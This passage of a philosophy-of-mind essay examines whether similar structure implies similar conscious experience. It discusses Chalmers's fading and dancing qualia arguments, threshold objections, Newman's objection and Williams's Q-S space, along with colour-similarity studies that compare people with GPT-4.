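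The rest of the argument is about which differences should count towards the distance between two systems. If Chalmers is right, replacing neurons with transistors adds nothing to that distance as long as the organisation stays the same. So anyone who uses his argument to defend Williams's inference from makeup to experience has to give up Williams's view that substance matters in itself.

John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which you go blind as the chips take over and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly describing a red object. You would then be right about your experience but unable to report it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could hold these new beliefs or correspond to your panic, because your remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done.

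A more serious objection is that Chalmers asks the sceptic to trust Joe. The sceptic already thinks that Robot is wrong when it claims to see red, and Joe's claims come from the same organisation. Chalmers answers that such a mistake is harder to accept in a conscious, rational being than in Robot, which the sceptic thinks is not conscious. He sets aside people who are blind and deny it, because their reasoning is impaired. But our evidence that rational beings can judge their own experiences comes from beings with ordinary brains, and whether it extends to a half-silicon brain is part of the dispute.

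Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* gives two assumptions that allow a sceptic to resist the argument, one of which concerns vagueness. Some intermediate systems might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, just as some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. We could then no longer assume that Joe definitely has a faint pink experience and is mistaken about it. Chalmers insists that his argument isn't an ordinary slippery slope, since he allows for a continuum and objects to what its middle would be like. That reply is less effective if there is no definite fact about what the middle is like.

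Chalmers accepts that we could replace your neurons with people who exchange messages by radio, and that the population as a whole would then have your experiences. Someone who finds this absurd may prefer to reject the argument's conclusion and accept Joe's errors. Chalmers replies that it seems equally strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do.

### Dancing qualia

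Even if fading qualia are impossible, Robot might experience blue where you experience red. Intermediate systems could then experience intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so the systems before and after some stage must differ noticeably in experience. These two systems, Ann and Bill, differ only in one circuit, which makes up a tenth of the brain.

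Chalmers then supposes that Ann has a copy of Bill's circuit as a backup, with a switch that selects which circuit is connected to the rest of her brain. When she flips the switch, she becomes in effect the same system as Bill, so her experience changes. Flipping it back and forth makes the colours "dance". But her organisation is the same with either circuit, so she doesn't hesitate, remark on anything or form a new judgement. He finds it extremely implausible that a rational person could pay full attention to such a change and fail to notice it.

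van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, reply that the argument equivocates and that nothing can close the resulting gap. One weakness is easy to see. To notice a change, Ann has to compare what she sees now with what she remembers. The set-up guarantees that this comparison gives the same result whichever circuit is in use, so her failure to notice can't be independent evidence that her experience stayed the same. Chalmers concedes that there would be no point in doing the experiment, because we already know what the subject would report.

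He has a good reason for keeping the premise that we can notice large changes. The molecules that carry out the brain's functions change all the time. If experience depended on them as well as on organisation, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing. Someone who rejects the premise needs another reason to think that they aren't.

The argument doesn't rule out every difference in experience. If two shades of dark red are separated by nine others, each indistinguishable from its neighbours, ten unnoticeable steps could lead from one shade to the other. The argument also can't be applied directly to systems that run at very different speeds, because a circuit from one wouldn't work in the other. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for a change of speed alone to invert someone's colour experience, but he doesn't rule it out.

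Both arguments concern systems with exactly the same organisation. No two people meet this condition, and neither do a person and any machine we are likely to build. Even if Chalmers is right, we still need the stability assumption to extend his conclusion to systems that are only approximately alike.

### Sleep and other thresholds

The assumption that similar structure means similar experience is most doubtful where consciousness begins or ends. In Williams's example, a sleeping brain has the same anatomy as a waking one and nearly the same connections. If we compared only those features, a very small structural difference would correspond to the difference between a vivid experience and possibly none.

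This may only show that we compared the wrong features, because recordings of electrical activity differ between deep sleep and waking. But more detail about a system's dispositions would not be enough. A transition matrix covers every state a brain can be in, so two identical brains have the same matrix even if one is asleep and the other awake. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring the two systems to be in corresponding states. A divergence therefore has to compare the systems' present states as well as how they would change.

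A real threshold would be harder to accommodate. Suppose experience is present (scored 1) when the strength of some feedback in the brain is at least 0.5, and absent (scored 0) when it is lower. Brains at 0.45 and 0.55 then require an L of at least 10, and brains at 0.495 and 0.505 require at least 100. Since we can always choose a closer pair, no finite L is large enough.

Experience could begin without a jump and still violate the assumption. In the simplest models of a magnet, magnetisation grows as the square root of how far the temperature is below a critical value. If experience grew this way with feedback above 0.5, an excess of 0.0001 would produce a level of 0.01, which is 100 times as large, and an excess of 0.000001 would produce a level of 0.001, which is 1,000 times as large. We could weaken the assumption by using the square root of the structural difference. Sufficiently similar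 systems would still have similar experiences, but reducing the bound on the difference in experience tenfold would require reducing the structural difference a hundredfold.

In physics, perfectly sharp transitions of this kind are idealisations that require infinitely many components. A brain has finitely many, so a change that looks abrupt may be steep but smooth. L would then be finite, but it could still be too large to be useful. If experience rises from 0 to 1 as feedback increases by 0.001, then L is at least 1,000. For two brains that differ by 0.01, the bound on their difference in experience is then at least 10, although the largest possible difference is 1.

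Kanai and Ma apply the assumption only to a class of systems, so we could restrict it to systems on one side of a threshold. Among healthy, awake adults, L might be modest, in which case a small structural difference between two friends would be good evidence that their experiences are similar. We can't use this restriction for an octopus or a machine, because we would first have to know which side of the threshold it was on.

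### Exclusion and living matter

Integrated information theory can produce jumps in a different way, because its exclusion postulate ties experience to the one level of detail where integrated information is greatest. Suppose a brain has 1.00 units of integrated information when we describe it neuron by neuron and 0.99 when we describe it by groups of neurons. Its experience then corresponds to the cause-effect structure of the neurons. If a slight change in the wiring raises the figure for the groups to 1.01, its experience corresponds instead to the structure of the groups, which may be quite different. The maximum has risen by only 0.01, but the character of the experience may have changed completely.

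A defender of the theory could keep the stability assumption by measuring the difference between the cause-effect structures that exclusion selects. The theory identifies experience with this structure, so the difference in structure would match the difference in experience. But a small change in wiring could still cause a jump in the selected structure, so a small measured difference in wiring wouldn't guarantee a small difference in experience. Kanai and Ma don't assume exclusion, and without it neither structure would have to replace the other.

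Biological naturalists such as Seth (2025) have a different objection, that the distance omits what matters. If consciousness depends on metabolism or on how living tissue maintains itself, these features belong in the relevant structure. A simulation of a brain would then be far from the brain even if it reproduced the firing of every neuron. This wouldn't imply that the simulation lacked experience, because the bound is uninformative when the distance is large. It would only remove one reason to think the simulation was like us.

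Kanai and Ma accept that the distance must include such features if they matter, but ask biological naturalists to say what role those features play. They treat microphysical details the same way. If tiny differences in some variable can greatly change experience, the distance has to include that variable.

This answer could make the assumption empty. Suppose every system is either alive or not, with nothing in between, and only living things are conscious. We could add 1 to the distance between any living system and any non-living one, and the jump in experience would no longer violate the assumption. But we could do the same for any threshold, adding 1 whenever two systems fall on opposite sides of it. The assumption has content only if we choose the distance before we know where experience changes.

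### Matching colours without labels

Researchers can measure one kind of structure in people, the pattern of similarities among colours. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected judgements about 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, whom they identified with an online version of a standard test. Participants rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged each group's ratings to get a table of distances between colours.

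They then compared the tables using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which finds the best match between two sets of distances without using the items' labels. An early abstract of *Is my "red" your "red"?* explains that if researchers assume from the start that one person's experience of a tomato corresponds to another's, they rule out the possibility that my red is your blue. The study used the colour names only to check the result. The matching rate is the percentage of colours that the method pairs with themselves, and guessing would give about 1.08%, or one colour in 93.

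Groups of people with typical colour vision could be aligned with each other in this way, but not with colour-blind people. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) compared the same data with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB describes colours by their amounts of red, green and blue light, and LAB is designed to reflect how different they look to people. The language models received each colour as a written code and rated how similar the colours were.

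| Compared with the colour-typical group | Rank correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| Colour-blind group | 0.57 | 7.53% |

The correlations assume that each colour corresponds to itself, as in ordinary representational similarity analysis. By that measure, LAB is almost as close to the typical group as GPT-4 is, but only GPT-4 has enough of the fine structure for most colours to be matched correctly without that assumption. A version of GPT-4 that received colour patches instead of codes gave broadly similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

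The failure to match the colour-blind group is reassuring, since other tests show that these people see colours differently. But a low matching rate doesn't always mean that two structures are far apart. Suppose the distances AB, AC and BC are 3, 4 and 4.1 for one person and 3, 4.1 and 4 for another. Corresponding distances differ by at most 0.1, but the best match swaps A and B, so only one item in three is matched correctly. The matching rate can therefore change abruptly when a structure is nearly symmetrical, which makes it a poor measure of distance for the stability assumption.

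The averages also hide differences between people. The researchers told the University of Tokyo that they couldn't draw conclusions about individual differences from a comparison of groups, and that they planned to align individuals next. Two groups could match closely even if some of their members had unusual colour vision.

The comparison with GPT-4 raises a more basic problem for any inference from this structure to experience. If matching colour similarities were enough for similar colour experience, GPT-4's colour experience would be closer than a colour-blind person's to that of someone with typical colour vision. Allen objects in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a language model can produce a matching structure without any colour experience. The ratings are also behaviour, which GPT-4 could have learned from text in which people describe colours as similar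 or different. A match between two people is better evidence of similar experience because they also have similar eyes and brains.

### Inverted spectra and symmetry

John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are systematically inverted, so that a tomato looks to one of them as grass looks to the other. Both call tomatoes red and grass green. If the inversion preserves every similarity between colours, no comparison of similarities can detect it.

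Whether our own range of colours allows such an inversion depends on how symmetrical it is. If twelve hues were equally spaced around a circle, we could rotate the circle to any of twelve positions, with or without reflecting it first, giving 24 ways to match the hues without changing any distance between them. Real colours are less symmetrical. Vivid yellow looks lighter than vivid blue, for example, so exchanging them would change their distances from white and black.

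The more such asymmetries there are, the fewer inversions preserve the structure. If only one match preserves it, my red can't play the role of your green without changing its relations to the other colours. But your colours might come from a range I have never experienced and still have the same pattern of similarities as mine. Allen similarly argues that two people could see every colour differently even if their colour experiences had the same structure.

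Chalmers's dancing qualia argument is aimed at inversions like this, but it applies only when the two systems have the same functional organisation. Matching tables of colour distances are a much weaker similarity, since very different mechanisms can produce the same table.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we claim only that some relation between a set of things has a certain structure, we claim little more than that the set has enough things in it. Suppose we pair each of 93 coins with a different colour and define the "distance" between any two coins as the distance between their paired colours. The coins now have the structure of human colour experience, although nothing about them has changed.

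The usual reply is that only real relations count, such as those that make a causal difference. The distances between the coins exist only in our list, whereas the similarity of two colours affects how easily a person confuses them. Kanai and Ma's conditions on intrinsic partitions, which they use to exclude arbitrary mappings of a rock, would also exclude the coins. Those conditions might not exclude GPT-4, because its ratings depend in a regular way on the colour codes. We could exclude it by requiring the relation to be *experienced* similarity, but that goes beyond structure, and we would have to know whether the system had experiences before comparing it with ourselves.

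A bolder structuralist holds that an experience is nothing more than its place in a network of relations. If that is right, colours cannot be inverted between two people whose whole networks match, so Locke's two people experience the same colours. We could then infer identical experience from identical structure, provided that we had included all the relations that matter.

Williams rejects this view in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*. He observes that a sighted person can easily imagine a shade between cobalt and royal blue, while someone blind from birth can't imagine any blue from a description. A blind person could memorise all the distances between the 93 colours and still not know what blue looks like. A structuralist can reply that memorising a table doesn't put someone's visual system into states that stand in those relations. The failure may show a limit of learning from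 descriptions rather than a quality of blue beyond its relations. Neither side seems able to settle this with more colour ratings.

### Locating a system in Q-S space

Williams (2025), in *Structure & Quality*, offers a way to express how far structure determines quality. By structure he means everything that an abstract description can capture completely, and by quality the felt character of experience. He places each system at a point (q̂, ŝ) in what he calls Q-S space. The coordinate ŝ measures how much knowing the structure reduces uncertainty about the quality, and q̂ measures the reverse. Both run from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (certainty). For a system with discrete states,

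ŝ = 1 − H(Quality | Structure) / H(Quality),

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a state. Williams's printed formula omits the "1 −", but his explanation and his worked example require it.

In that example, a system has three structural states, 0, 1 and 2. States 0 and 1 have one quality and state 2 has another. The structure determines the quality, so ŝ is 1. If all three states are equally likely, knowing the quality still leaves an average of 0.667 of the original 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the structure, because states 0 and 1 can't be told apart, so q̂ is about 0.579.

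Williams distinguishes five possible relationships:

- In a bare functionalist system, only structure matters, and qualities either don't exist or have no correlation with it.
- In a structurally determined system, structure fixes quality, but quality has no effect on what happens next. Here ŝ is 1.
- In a qualitatively determined system, quality fixes structure, so q̂ is 1.
- In a mixed system, what happens next depends on both, and neither determines the other.
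- In an equivalent system, each determines the other, and we can describe the same changes completely in terms of either one. Both coordinates are 1.

Suppose tomatoes and grass are equally common, and one person in ten has an inverted spectrum although everyone has the same structure. Knowing that someone's visual system is in its tomato state then leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which colour they experience, so ŝ is about 0.53. If half the population had inverted spectra, ŝ would be 0.

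The stability assumption requires ŝ to be 1 among the systems it covers. If the same structure could have two different qualities, there would be a difference in experience with no difference in structure, and no value of L would satisfy the assumption. But an ŝ of 1 isn't enough for stability. A system whose experience switches on at exactly 0.5 also has an ŝ of 1, because its structure always determines whether it is conscious.

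For continuous quantities, Williams suggests using a correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in one quantity we can predict on average from the other. This ratio can be zero even when one quantity gives information about the other. For example, if a structural quantity varies evenly between −1 and 1 and the quality is its square, knowing the quality narrows the structure to two values. Their average is always zero, so q̂ is also zero.

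To calculate either coordinate for a real system, we would need to know how often each quality occurs with each structure. Williams's examples come from simulated grids of coloured cells, where the programmer decides which colour goes with which arrangement. We can record a brain's structure, but we have only reports of the quality, and a report is a physical event that structure may explain completely. A perfect correlation between brain activity and reports of red would be compatible both with an ŝ of 1 and with an inverted spectrum in half the population.

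Some observations could still narrow the possibilities. In a mixed system, physical causes would not fully determine what happens next, and Williams notes that this would be observable in principle. But a structurally determined system would behave exactly like one with the same structure and no qualities. If physics explained everything a brain does, we would still have no way to measure whether its ŝ was 1 or 0.
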